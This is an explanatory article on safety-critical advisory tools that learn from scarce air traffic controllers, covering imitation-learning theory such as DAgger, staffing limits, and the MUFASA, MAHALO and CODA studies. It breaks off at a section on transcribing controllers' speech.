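# Learning from scarce experts while a safety-critical system is in service

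## Why a system might learn from experts after it enters service

An air traffic controller watches a block of airspace on radar and instructs pilots so that their aircraft stay apart. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and a software tool proposes that one turn onto a heading of 120 degrees. The controller can pass the instruction on, ignore it, or send the aircraft onto 140 degrees instead. After a year, whoever runs the tool would have a long record of cases where a qualified person preferred a different answer, and would have to decide whether the tool should learn from it.

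Engineers usually train and test a safety-critical system, then leave it unchanged once people depend on it. Training on a fixed body of data before a system goes into use is *offline learning*. In *learning in operation*, the system instead learns while it is in service, from what happens and from what people say or do. The heading in the example is an *advisory*, an action that the system proposes and a human may accept, change or reject. Controllers do not generally have such advice today. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the British air traffic provider NATS, reports that present tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but leave the choice of action entirely to the controller.

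### Ways of learning and kinds of feedback

In supervised learning, engineers give a program many examples, each with the right answer attached as a *label*, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with what an expert did in it, and training produces a *policy*, the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on a fixed set of expert records.

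In reinforcement learning, a program learns without correct answers to copy, by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. Someone must first define the reward, which is hard when good work is hard to measure. Trial and error is also an undesirable way to learn about aircraft in flight. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe a way to address the first problem, which is to use people's reactions to the system's behaviour instead of a reward that a designer set in advance.

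Those reactions come in several forms, and they differ in what they cost the expert and in how much they tell the learner.

A *demonstration* is a detailed record of the expert doing the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as independent of any particular run by the learner, so it has no connection with the system's own faults.

An *intervention* does have that connection, because the expert takes over from a running system or corrects it. Kaufmann and colleagues separate interventions made during the action from corrections made afterwards. A correction leaves a record of both the original behaviour and the improved one, whereas an intervention leaves the outcome of the original unknown. When the controller replaces 120 degrees with 140, the aircraft flies 140, and we can only estimate whether 120 would also have worked.

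To give a *rating*, an expert judges one piece of behaviour by itself, as good or bad or on a scale. With no fixed point of comparison, the expert may be harsher on some days than on others. A *preference* states that one of two or more behaviours is better. Preferences reduce this drift somewhat and are usually easier to give, but each one carries little information because it does not show how much better the chosen behaviour was, or why.

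In *silent acceptance*, the controller lets the advisory through without comment. This is implicit feedback, a by-product of work done for another purpose, and it takes by far the least effort to gather. It is also the hardest kind to interpret, because the controller may have thought the heading excellent or merely tolerable, or may have been too busy with another aircraft to consider it.

### A frozen model, versioned updates and live updates

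Discussions of learning systems often run together three arrangements that carry very different risks.

When a model is frozen, nothing that happens in service changes the system's policy, but the system can still call for help. A human in the loop is therefore not evidence that a system is learning. For example, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of robot fleets with remote human supervisors, describes robots that request assistance when they need it even though their policy no longer changes.

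Under *versioned updates*, the operator collects data from service, trains a new model partly on that data, and tests it as a fixed version before releasing it. The heading tool would behave the same way from January to June, then change with a July release. Its faults would last until the next release, but the operator would have tested every version in use.

A *live update* takes effect in service without a separate test of the new version. The correction from 120 to 140 degrees would change the policy that produces the next advisory, perhaps for a different controller. Hoque and colleagues use "continual learning" for a deployed policy that changes indefinitely as intervention data arrives, and add that any robot can share its data with the whole fleet. Sharing would spread a mistaken correction as quickly as a good one.

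Versioned and live updates can use the same feedback, so the value of experts' corrections is not by itself a reason to apply them live.

### Why copying an expert can fail

The technical case for interaction starts with *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets. Some of this shift comes from changes in the world, such as new routes and new kinds of aircraft. A policy also causes shift through its own actions. An expert's records mostly cover the situations an expert gets into, so a learner that makes a small error ends up in a slightly different situation, where it has fewer examples to go on and is more likely to err again.

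Suppose a learner makes one decision at each step of a T-step task and, in situations from the expert's own runs, chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. If errors had no effect on later steps, the learner would make about εT of them per run. But an error can happen at any of the T steps, and each one can lead to errors on up to T steps, so the bound on errors per run becomes εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this result from earlier work and note that it is tight, meaning that on some tasks the number of errors does grow with the square of the task's length.

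With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes in 100 decisions, even for a learner that agreed with the expert 999 times in 1,000 during testing. In a simple bad case, the first mistake makes every later decision wrong as well. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is about 9.5%, and the average is about 4.9 mistakes per run, all of them concentrated in about one run in ten.

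Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner's current policy runs the task, so that the situations are ones the learner itself brings about. In some variants the expert's choices still steer for part of the time.
3. The expert states the right action for every situation visited.
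4. These labels join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

How much this helps depends on u, the most mistakes a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times ε, the chance that the two disagree, so T replacements add at most uTε. If the expert can recover immediately, u is about 1, and the earlier numbers give a bound of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes instead of 10. If a wrong action can add ten mistakes, the bound is 1. If it can ruin the entire run, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

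These figures compare guarantees and are not forecasts. The two values of ε measure different things, because the first comes from situations the expert encounters and the second from situations the learner encounters, where a low error is harder to reach. The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a constant term that does not shrink as ε falls.

The effect appears in practice, at least in games. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart round a floating track in *Super Tux Kart*, using about 1,000 images per lap labelled with a human expert's steering. When they trained it only on the expert's own laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and none contained a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copied policy left Mario stuck against obstacles because the expert always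 jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

DAgger needed an expert label for every situation visited, roughly 15,000 for the kart. For Mario, labels were effectively unlimited because the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. DAgger assumes that the expert always answers and that the answers are worth copying. It also assumes that some available policy can achieve a low error on the situations visited, and that a half-trained policy can be allowed to make mistakes, as in the kart game, where a kart that falls returns to the middle of the track. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, cautions that DAgger's bounds rest on assumptions of this kind and do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) objects that continual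 access to the expert may not be feasible in many settings.

An advisory tool also fits the scheme awkwardly if the controller overrides every poor heading. The traffic then follows the controller's choices, so the tool never reaches the situations that its own errors would have created. The corrections teach it about the combined system of human and tool. That is what it should learn while the controller stays in charge, but it is weak preparation for acting alone.

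### How strong the case for interaction is

Later theory has weakened the argument from T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of the gap comes from how the copying is done. In the older analysis, the learner is trained by counting its disagreements with the expert. The 2024 paper instead uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the same policy is used at every step, the expert is deterministic, and the learner can represent the expert's policy, then the shortfall from pure copying also grows only linearly with the length of the task. Under those conditions, interaction cannot in general improve on pure copying without further assumptions about the policies.

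In physical control, errors can grow much faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. It constructs tasks on which the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system being controlled is stable and the expert is simple. The learner can avoid this growth by committing to short sequences of actions or using a less regular kind of policy, and copying also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns from expert records alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

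These comparisons leave out the unit in which the expert's effort is measured, which matters when experts are scarce. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single answers. Their method, a variant of DAgger, runs the current policy, picks one situation from the run, asks the expert about that situation only, and updates the policy. Let C be the effort of giving one such answer relative to one recorded step of a demonstration, and R the largest total reward a run can earn. Their bounds favour asking when C is well below R/μ, where μ corresponds to u above. If R is 100 and repairing a mistake loses 1 unit of reward, asking can still be better when an answer takes many times the effort of a recorded step. If repairing a mistake loses 50 units, the advantage is gone by the time an answer takes twice the effort.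 In four simulated movement tasks, with trained networks standing in for the expert, the method often needed far fewer labels than copying did, and on several tasks it matched or beat copying with half as many. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

In air traffic control, recoverability therefore matters more than the square in the original bound. Trainees on the introductory course that Carvell and colleagues describe must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet vertically, and they learn to work so that this separation will hold even if they issue no further instruction. That habit makes most errors easy to correct. One more radio call can fix a heading that takes an aircraft somewhat wide, but it may be impossible to recover from a climb through another aircraft's level a few seconds before the two cross.

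None of this theory requires live updates. In the DAgger experiments, the policy stayed fixed throughout each round and retraining happened between rounds, which is closer to a rapid series of versions than to live updating.

### Why controllers have few answers to spare

Suppose the heading tool reconsiders its advice every ten seconds, and a controller needs fifteen seconds to judge a situation and record an answer. One hour of traffic then produces 360 situations, which take the controller an hour and a half to label. Later methods reduce the labelling by asking about only some of the situations visited, as *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, but a suitably qualified person still has to answer.

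Air traffic controllers take a long time to train. At NATS, trainees start with a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises, then complete further stages before they get a licence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows two to three years for a new hire to train and certify, according to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. In the 2025 fiscal year, it hired 2,028 trainees and lost 1,460 people, including those who failed or left during training.

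The plan sets a full staffing target of 12,563 certified controllers. About 11,000 were in post in April 2026, which leaves a gap of nearly 1,600. AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026) gives the previous year's target as 14,633, and the gap would be about 3,600 by that measure. The FAA lowered the target by adopting a new staffing model, which assumes that each controller is available for more operational duty. Flying magazine reported that the controllers' union had no part in drawing up the plan and disputes the model.

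National totals also overstate how many controllers can answer a given question, because each controller is certified for a particular facility. Of the roughly 4,000 controllers in training in April 2026, about 1,000 had already certified at one facility and were requalifying at another. In September 2025, the New York approach facility had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160, and Napa Tower in California had eight, according to FAA figures. A tool meant to learn how Napa handles its traffic would have eight fully certified controllers to learn from, some of them off duty at any given time.

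Controllers on duty are already busy. In 2025, controllers in the United States spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift controlling traffic. Some of the remaining time already goes to other duties, and the FAA wants to raise the time spent on traffic above five hours through better scheduling. Overtime stood at 7.3%, the highest rate in a series that begins in 2008, and the agency links chronic overtime to fatigue and burnout. Labelling would also compete with teaching for controllers' time. The plan names training capacity as the main limit on growth and lists instructor availability among the possible bottlenecks.

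A controller's first obligation is to the aircraft on the display, so controllers will give the least feedback when traffic is heaviest, which is also when a tool's errors would matter most. Anyone who proposes to train a system on its experts' answers has to establish whether there is enough feedback, including on situations that rarely arise in ordinary shifts. The feedback must also be right, and it may not be if a controller accepts a suggestion in a hurry or follows a personal habit. Finally, the developer has to establish whether the retrained system is still safe, because retraining on even perfect answers creates a new policy, which can behave differently in situations nobody asked about.

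## Conflict advice learned from air traffic controllers' own solutions

Researchers in Europe and Singapore have recorded how air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and have used the recordings to build advisory tools. Whether such a tool can learn from its users depends on how many solutions a controller can supply and how consistent those solutions are. The researchers' experiments, all in simulators, bear on both questions.

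### One conflict with several good answers

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will lose the required separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. The controller resolves it by turning one of them or changing its level or speed.

A program can detect the conflict from the two aircraft's positions and velocities. Let w be the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and r its relative velocity. If both hold their course and speed, they reach their *closest point of approach* after a time t = −(w · r)/|r|², when they are |w + rt| apart.

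Suppose two aircraft fly at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is eastbound, 40 miles short of the point where their tracks cross, and the other is northbound, 43 miles short. Their relative position is w = (40, −43) and their relative velocity is r = (−8, 8), so they are closest after t = 664/128, or about 5.2 minutes, when they are 2.1 miles apart. If the eastbound aircraft immediately turns 15 degrees right, it passes behind the other at 5.6 miles, and a 20-degree turn widens the gap to 8.1. If it turns 15 degrees left, it passes in front at 9.8 miles. The controller could also keep the eastbound aircraft on course and turn the northbound one 10 degrees left, for a gap of 7.2 miles, or have either one climb.

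Controllers can keep the same aircraft apart in different ways, so two controllers can give different labels for the same situation without either being wrong. A program that averaged a 15-degree left turn with a 15-degree right turn would advise the pilot to fly straight on into the conflict.

### Strategic conformance and the disguised replays

When a conflict has several safe solutions, a controller may reject a sound suggestion because he or she would have solved the problem differently. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues use the term *strategic conformance* for the apparent match between a person's decision strategy and a machine's. A tool conforms if its solutions look like the controller's, however it computed them.

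The MUFASA project tested the idea without first building a good model. Sixteen professional controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Researchers later showed them advice that supposedly came from automation, but some of it was the controllers' own earlier solutions, disguised so that they would not recognise them. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that controllers accepted this conformal advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

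Controllers still rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the page for a follow-up project. The page suggests that controllers may be inconsistent over time, or may dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. Either way, the figure suggests that even a model that reproduced each controller's past behaviour perfectly would have had only about 76% of its advice accepted in that experiment, and a real model would be a less faithful copy.

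Some doubt remains about the benefit itself. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, repeated the comparison with nine trainee controllers. The trainees accepted conformal solutions more often, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine participants, the study could not distinguish a modest effect from no effect.

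### Learning from one controller's 500 answers

Replaying a controller's solution works only for a conflict the controller has already solved, so a new conflict requires a model. *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions* describes a model that Tran, Pham and colleagues built at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore from a single controller's solutions.

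Their program showed him 500 computer-generated conflicts, one at a time. Each involved five aircraft at the same speed, two of which would lose separation in four to eight minutes. He clicked on one aircraft's path and dragged a turning point across the screen while the display showed whether the new path was clear. The aircraft would fly to that point and then to its original exit point, so each answer was one pair of coordinates. The researchers used 400 of the answers for training and kept 100 for testing.

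The program was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty in place of a reward. It proposed a turning point and received a penalty with two parts. The first, with a weight of 1,000, depended only on geometry and was zero if the path stayed clear of every other aircraft. The second, with a weight of 1.5, grew with the distance between the program's turning point and the controller's. The program therefore learned above all to avoid conflicts and, among the safe paths, to choose those close to the controller's. Using human feedback to adjust a reward in this way is called *reward shaping*.

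This approach makes good use of scarce labels. In behaviour cloning, the learner learns about one action in one situation from each answer. Here the program could try up to 20 turning points on the same conflict in each training episode and get a score for each one, and judging their safety took none of the controller's time. At fifteen seconds per answer, 500 answers would take him about two hours.

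On the 100 test conflicts, more than 65% of the program's turning points lay within roughly 10 nautical miles of the controller's. That is a loose standard, because it is twice the minimum separation. It also measures how closely the program's solutions resembled the controller's, not whether a controller would accept them. The test left out climbs, speed changes and conflicts among more than two aircraft. Tran and colleagues assumed that the controller had followed a consistent strategy throughout, and called for closer study of whether controllers do.

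In a thesis from the same university, *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, Guleria (2024) studied this with eight controllers and a simulated sector of Singapore's airspace. Each controller had a distinct strategy, and the strategies differed most in the direction and size of the turns. The controllers' choices also depended on which aircraft would reach the conflict point first and how close that point was to the sector boundary. Guleria then trained models to imitate the controllers, some individually and some as groups. Even with up to 7.5% noise added to the data, the models matched the controllers' choice of which aircraft to turn more than 92.7% of the time and predicted the new heading with an average error below 5.3 degrees. When controllers later chose among solutions, they picked ones that matched their own strategy in over 70% of scenarios, though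 as in MUFASA, a sizeable minority of their choices did not match.

### How MAHALO recorded and modelled its controllers

MAHALO, short for Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation, compared personal models with the alternatives in a larger group of working controllers. It was a project of SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. The project's papers give different numbers of participants. Westin and colleagues report 34 controllers, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data. Of the 32 they analysed, 18 took part in a trial in Italy and 14 in one in Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 in one place and 36 in another. The results that follow are for the 32.

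Each controller began by solving 36 conflicts without advice, in six traffic scenarios repeated six times each. The researchers could rotate the airspace to make the repeats hard to recognise. A scenario ran for two and a half minutes at double speed, with up to 22 aircraft on the display. In each one, a single pair of aircraft at the same altitude was on course to reach the same point at the same moment, so that the geometry would not suggest which should go first.

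The researchers turned each recorded solution into a training example. The input was a 128-by-64-pixel image of the *solution space diagram*, a display that marks in red the combinations of heading and speed that would bring an aircraft into conflict. A convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images, chose one of sixteen labels for each image. Each label stood for a range of turns, eight to the left and eight to the right, up to 45 degrees and mostly in steps of five. If a controller turned aircraft A 15 degrees to the right, the example paired the image with the label for aircraft A and a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees. Because the network picks one range, it avoids the error of averaging a left turn and a right turn.

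Westin and colleagues wanted three sources of advice to compare:

- A *personal* model would reproduce one controller's preferences.
- A *group* model would learn from the pooled answers of many controllers.
- An *optimised* model would ignore controllers' answers altogether. It used an existing formula that treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other traffic repels an aircraft and its destination attracts it. Reinforcement learning set how much separation the formula aimed for and how far ahead it acted, with the goal of avoiding losses of separation and keeping detours short.

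Each controller had supplied too little data to train a personal model properly, and the networks were unstable and performed poorly. The researchers therefore built the personal models themselves, by looking for consistent patterns in how each controller had solved repeats of the same conflict. Only the group models were trained on controllers' answers by machine learning. The Italian model used 720 recorded solutions, and the Swedish model used 1,296 from both countries. At 36 solutions per controller, those totals correspond to 20 and 36 controllers, slightly more than the numbers analysed.

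The same controllers returned to supervise an automated agent six weeks after the recordings in Italy and four weeks after those in Sweden. The agent handled routine traffic and proposed a heading whenever it found a conflict. The researchers reused two of the six scenarios, with aircraft converging at 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other. Each proposal came with one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, the line with the solution space diagram, or both with a text stating the target separation. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of three models, three explanation levels and two conflicts.

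A controller could follow the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. Only the Swedish version had a button for rejecting the advice outright, which let the controller move the other aircraft. After each response, the simulation paused and the controller rated the advice.

### How the controllers responded

The source of the advice mattered, but no source was consistently best. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the conditions had the same effect. The last column shows how far, on average, controllers moved the separation from the advised target.

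| Trial and conflict | Agreement with the advice | Advice generally accepted as given | Average change to planned separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised rated above personal and group (p = .003) | Optimised | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 miles (p = .007) |
| Italy, 134° | Depended on the level of explanation (p = .011) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
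| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised rated above group (p < .001) | Personal | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 miles (p = .046) |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group rated above optimised (p < .001) | Personal and group | Largest for optimised (p < .001) |

The result from the Italian 68-degree conflict counts most against personalisation. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the advice meant to match them. With the lowest level of explanation, they also rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of solving the conflict (Z = −2.81, p = .005).

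The evidence on acceptance is weaker than the table suggests. The overall tests were significant for three of the four conflicts, with chi-squared values of 25.49, 30.17 and 21.67 on 8 degrees of freedom, but they compared all nine combinations of model and explanation at once. When Westin and colleagues compared pairs of conditions and corrected for the number of comparisons, two differences in acceptance remained significant, both in Sweden and neither involving personal advice. Controllers favoured optimised over group advice in the 68-degree conflict (p = .004) and the reverse in the 134-degree conflict (p = .005).

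Response time varied significantly in only one of the four cases, the Swedish 68-degree conflict (F(2, 26) = 6.43, p = .005), where controllers responded to personal advice faster than to group advice (p = .003). Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Their Swedish agreement ratings support this conclusion, but their acceptance data support it only weakly.

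Fuller explanations had no significant effect overall on how favourably controllers responded, though the data leaned towards less favourable responses. Westin and colleagues plausibly suggest that once the display shows that the advice aims for a gap of 10 miles, a controller who prefers 7 can see the disagreement and correct it. An explanation helps people judge advice, and they will sometimes decide it is wrong for them.

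That account fits a further analysis, in which the researchers split the controllers in each trial into two halves according to how closely their usual separation matched the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with full explanation, the median change to the planned separation was zero for the half with the closer match and 2.57 miles for the other half (p < .001). In the Swedish one, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles (p = .038). These results call for some caution because the researchers may have run many tests. If they compared the halves on all seven of their measures, at three levels of explanation, for two conflicts in two countries, they made 84 tests, and about four would be significant by chance. They report eleven significant results, ten of which favour the half with the closer match. The tests are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain this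 result.

### How far 36 answers go

The 36 answers average just over two for each of the sixteen labels, and they describe only six basic conflicts. From so few examples, a network can learn almost nothing about where the boundaries between kinds of answer should lie.

Most controllers also changed their solution when a conflict was repeated, varying the aircraft they turned, the direction of the turn or the size of the gap. A few solved it in much the same way every time, turning the same aircraft behind the other with a similar gap. This supports the first explanation for the rejected replays in MUFASA, that controllers are inconsistent over time. It also means that six answers to one conflict can amount to two or three strategies with a couple of examples each. Westin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a personal model was trained on each of twelve novices' own solutions. These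 models did better than group models and predicted best for the most consistent novices.

When labels are scarce, repeating a conflict leaves fewer of them for new conflicts. Six different conflicts would have taught the network more about the task than the same conflict six times, but without the repeats nobody would have known how unreliable a single answer was.

One of MAHALO's two ways to cope with the shortage was to pool controllers' data, which gave the Italian group model 20 times as much data as one controller could provide. But a pooled model reflects the group's typical answer, and Swedish controllers rated that answer lowest in the 68-degree conflict. In the 134-degree conflict, they clearly preferred group advice to optimised advice. Cocchioni and colleagues' view that shaping advice to a group's preferences adds nothing to acceptance or agreement is therefore too strong for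 that conflict.

The other way is to learn less about each controller. Westin and colleagues single out the preferred separation as the most promising thing to personalise, and estimating a single number takes far fewer answers than estimating a whole policy. Suppose a controller's chosen gap varies from conflict to conflict with a standard deviation of 2 miles. The average over 36 independent answers would then have a standard error of 2/√36, or about a third of a mile, which is precise enough to distinguish a controller who prefers 7 miles from one who prefers 10. Controllers in the study also tended to fall into two clusters by average gap, and placing a newcomer in one of them would take even fewer answers.

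Cocchioni and colleagues call for much more data from each individual, collected over a longer period, to build fuller personal models, and suggest adding synthetic examples. Daily use of a tool would be an obvious source of such data, but MAHALO learned only offline. The researchers recorded the controllers, built the models, and kept the models fixed while the controllers used them. Even so, the second session produced the kind of feedback that learning in operation would rely on. Thirty-two controllers with 18 runs each gave 576 responses to advice, and every nudge paired a proposed heading with the one the controller preferred.

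### Should a tool copy a controller's habits?

A controller's usual solution may send aircraft further off course than necessary, or reflect a rule of thumb from a sector where traffic flowed differently. Cocchioni and colleagues acknowledge that a model built to mimic one controller could make the whole system suboptimal. They recommend testing personalised tools against performance targets even when controllers are consistent enough to model.

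Copying controllers' own solutions also gives up part of the reason for having advice. A tool that proposes what the controller was about to do anyway may save time, but it offers no second opinion and is likely to share the controller's blind spots. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that the full benefit of decision aids depends on solutions that differ from what the person would have chosen. Because people readily accept their own mistakes, high acceptance doesn't show that the advice is good, and it would be a misleading signal to train on.

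One argument for advice that conforms to controllers' own solutions is that nobody may know the optimal solution. MAHALO's optimised model aimed for a gap of 6.6 miles in the 68-degree conflict in Italy and 10.7 miles in the same conflict in Sweden, because the researchers had given the learning program different options to choose from. The advice came 20 seconds into the scenario in Italy and more than a minute and a half into it in Sweden. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers in both halves of the sample reduced the gap that the optimised advice proposed, in keeping with their habit of using less spacing.

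Disagreement also distracts controllers from live traffic, because working out why a tool chose a different aircraft takes attention. Westin and colleagues argue that, in urgent situations with no agreed best solution, performance depends more on whether the controller can cope with the work than on saving a few more miles.

These arguments can be reconciled by first deciding which solutions are good enough, then choosing the one the controller would prefer. Tran and colleagues used a penalty that gives safety far more weight than resemblance to the controller's own solutions, so the controller's habits mainly affect the choice among paths that are already clear of traffic. A limit on detours could work the same way. Cocchioni and colleagues similarly argue that a tool should look for the best solution, adjust it to the individual where appropriate, and explain why when it departs from what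 the individual prefers.

Another SESAR trial compares advice learned from real controllers' decisions with advice from a method based on expert judgement. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that eight controllers, each with over ten years of experience, worked under three conditions: with a conflict-detection tool alone, with the tool and the learned advice, and with the tool and the judgement-based advice. When the site reported on the trial, SESAR considered it too early to give outcomes.

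### What AI4REALNET means by co-learning

The projects described so far collect answers first and build the tool afterwards. AI4REALNET, a European project running from 2023 to 2027, aims for a closer exchange between people and AI. It covers electricity grids, railways and air traffic, and distinguishes three arrangements: full human control, full AI control, and *co-learning* in between.

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe co-learning as people and AI continuously learning from each other to improve their joint performance. People learn partly by using feedback and experiment to form an accurate picture of how the AI behaves. The paper's most explicit proposal for how the AI would learn concerns electricity grids, where an assistant would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines and keep learning from operators'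 responses. The assistant would therefore learn while in operation, but Mussi and colleagues don't specify whether each lesson would update the live system immediately or wait for a tested version. They note that real examples of co-learning remain limited.

AI4REALNET's air traffic case is about sector planning rather than conflict resolution. Supervisors divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers, and split or merge the sectors as traffic and staffing change, with no integrated tool to help them. The project proposes a system that predicts when the division should change and either recommends a plan or carries it out. A supervisor usually has more time to consider a new sector plan than a controller has to separate two aircraft, so it is easier to ask the supervisor for feedback.

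CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of the project's work from October 2024 to September 2025, lists an interactive form of the optimisation method CMA-ES for this task. CMA-ES generates a batch of candidate plans, scores them, and draws the next batch from nearer the better ones. In an interactive version, a person can steer the search. Adapting to someone within a single search is a smaller change than altering a policy that will later advise other people. The summary also describes new scenarios for BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, and a set of test protocols with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across the three industries. It gives no results from trials with air traffic controllers, so co-learning in this field had still only reached methods and test plans by September 2025.

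In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues at Nanyang propose something similar, which they call co-evolution. AI tools would learn from controllers' corrections, and controllers would develop new skills as the tools improve. The researchers also note that the more a system changes, the harder it becomes for people to predict what it will do. A controller who has learned that a tool always turns the faster aircraft may be surprised once a colleague's corrections have taught it to do something else. Pham and colleagues suggest that explanations could help, but in MAHALO fuller explanations did not make controllers more willing to agree with the advice.

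### When a system may interrupt

A tool that learns during a shift also has to choose when to ask the controller a question. The SESAR project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) worked on the measurements this choice would require, in order to decide when an assistant should offer to take over routine work.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA's decision rule, which uses separate indices for traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's mental state. The mental state index uses body signals such as brain activity measured by electroencephalography (EEG). Each index has one value for the present and one for the near future, and each value is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). A weighted sum combines the two values, and the highest of the three sums becomes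 the overall score. If the weights are 0.6 for the present and 0.4 for the future, medium traffic that will soon be high scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

As the score rises, the assistant moves from watching and informing, to recommending that it take over a task, to taking over the task while the controller can still veto it. The mode changes only after the score has stayed past a threshold for a minimum time, and the threshold for stepping up is higher than the one for stepping down. These rules keep the assistant from switching rapidly back and forth. If the estimate of mental state is missing or uncertain, the assistant may not take over tasks on its own initiative. In this design, conflict resolution always stays with the controller.

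Four controllers tried a prototype in a simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025) reports in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that EEG reliably measured all the mental states the project tracked as they occurred. Predicting those states was harder. Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. The prototype handed whole flights to an AI assistant but did not significantly change mental workload, partly because the controllers had to monitor the aircraft they had handed over. CODA's announcement of the final results nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. With only four participants, the simulation is weak evidence for either claim.

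CODA did not use its estimates to time requests for feedback, but a system could use the same score to do so. It would stay silent when the score was high, and could ask a question when the score was low and not expected to rise. Traffic and task load might be enough for this, and the system can compute both without sensors on the controller's body. An uncertain estimate would be a reason not to ask.

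This timing would leave the tool with few answers about busy periods. The tool could save a difficult situation and ask about it after the rush, but the controller would then have more time to judge the decision than he or she had to make it. In MUFASA, controllers rejected almost a quarter of their own earlier solutions when they saw them again. A delayed answer may likewise differ from what the controller did at the time, and the tool would need a way to decide which to learn from.

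## Controller speech recognition and labels taken from the operation itself

Air traffic controllers give most of their instructions by radio, then enter them into a computer by mouse or keyboard. Speech recognition software can make these entries instead. *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 2022 simulation of the Vienna approach, the software cut the time twelve controllers spent clicking from 12,700 seconds to about 400. With the software, 4% of instructions were missing from the display or wrong, compared with 11% when controllers entered everything by hand.

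Controller speech recognition software learns from transcribed recordings, so it needs expert labels just as an advisory tool does. But each recording has a correct transcript, and researchers have found ways to check machine-made transcripts against other data from the operation.

### What an hour of transcribed speech costs

Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026) note in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* that radio channels are noisy and that controllers speak about six words per second, compared with four in ordinary conversation. Accents vary from place to place, even among Swiss controllers. Each airport also has its own waypoints, the named positions that aircraft fly to, and these names rarely occur in other speech. A recogniser trained for one airport therefore tends to do badly at another.

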